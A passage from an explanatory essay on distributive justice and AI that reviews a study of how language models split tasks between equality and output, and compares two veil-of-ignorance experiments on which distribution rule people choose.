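All 20 models distributed tasks less equally than random choice, and 15 of them had a lower overall score. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models lean towards utilitarianism. But they treat each task as a benefit to its recipient, and by that measure a task adds the same amount to total utility whoever gets it. Maximising total utility is therefore no reason to favour the strong recipients. The models favoured output, which isn't part of any recipient's utility.

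This may go too far even as a description of priorities. A model optimising only for output could have followed the rule in the last row, which was much more efficient than any of the models. Several models instead relied on recipients' initial ratings and gave too little weight to their performance. Each model also had access to only its three most recent turns. Some of the inequality may therefore come from poor judgement or missing information.

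The models' choices were also easy to change. When DeepSeek-V3 had to explain its choice in one sentence, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Shi and colleagues also tried four kinds of persuasion on ten of the models. Promising a reward for equal distributions or threatening a penalty for unequal ones raised equality by 0.08 on average, and lowered efficiency by 7.3 and 6.3 points respectively. Appeals to fairness raised equality by only 0.02 or 0.03. Since a sentence in the prompt can change the trade-off, a developer who wants a particular welfare function shouldn't count on a model to follow it by default. The tests date from 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

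### Which rule people choose

Researchers have also tested Rawls's and Harsanyi's thought experiments by asking people to choose a rule before they know how it will affect them. In *Choices of Principles of Distributive Justice in Experimental Groups* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987), groups of five students agreed on a principle for distributing income. Each student then received a payment based on a randomly assigned place in the distribution.

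Hardly any groups chose to maximise the lowest income, the choice Rawls would have expected. Most chose to maximise the average, provided that nobody fell below a minimum the group set. This minimum resembles the poverty line that would protect Jones in the transmitter room, and in both cases someone has to decide how high to set it.

A later experiment seems to favour Rawls. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) asked 2,508 people in five studies whether an AI assistant helping a group should give priority to the worst-off member or try to maximise the group's total. People who didn't know their own position in the group chose to help the worst-off more often than people who did. They also gave fairness as their reason more often, and were more likely to keep to their choice after learning their position. Their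 attitudes to risk didn't adequately explain the choice.

The two results can be reconciled because the students could choose a minimum income combined with a high average, while the people choosing a principle for the assistant had only two options. Someone who wanted to protect the worst-off up to a point, and cared about the total beyond that, might well have chosen to help the worst-off. So the second experiment shows that people are more likely to favor priority for the worst-off when they don't know their own position, but it doesn't show that they would accept maximin however much everyone else lost.

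Both experiments measured what people received in units that were the same for everyone, such as money, so participants could choose between rules without first asking whether a unit meant the same to each person. A developer who applies the participants' choice to reward functions learned from comparisons still has to answer that question. To use maximin, she also has to find a common zero.
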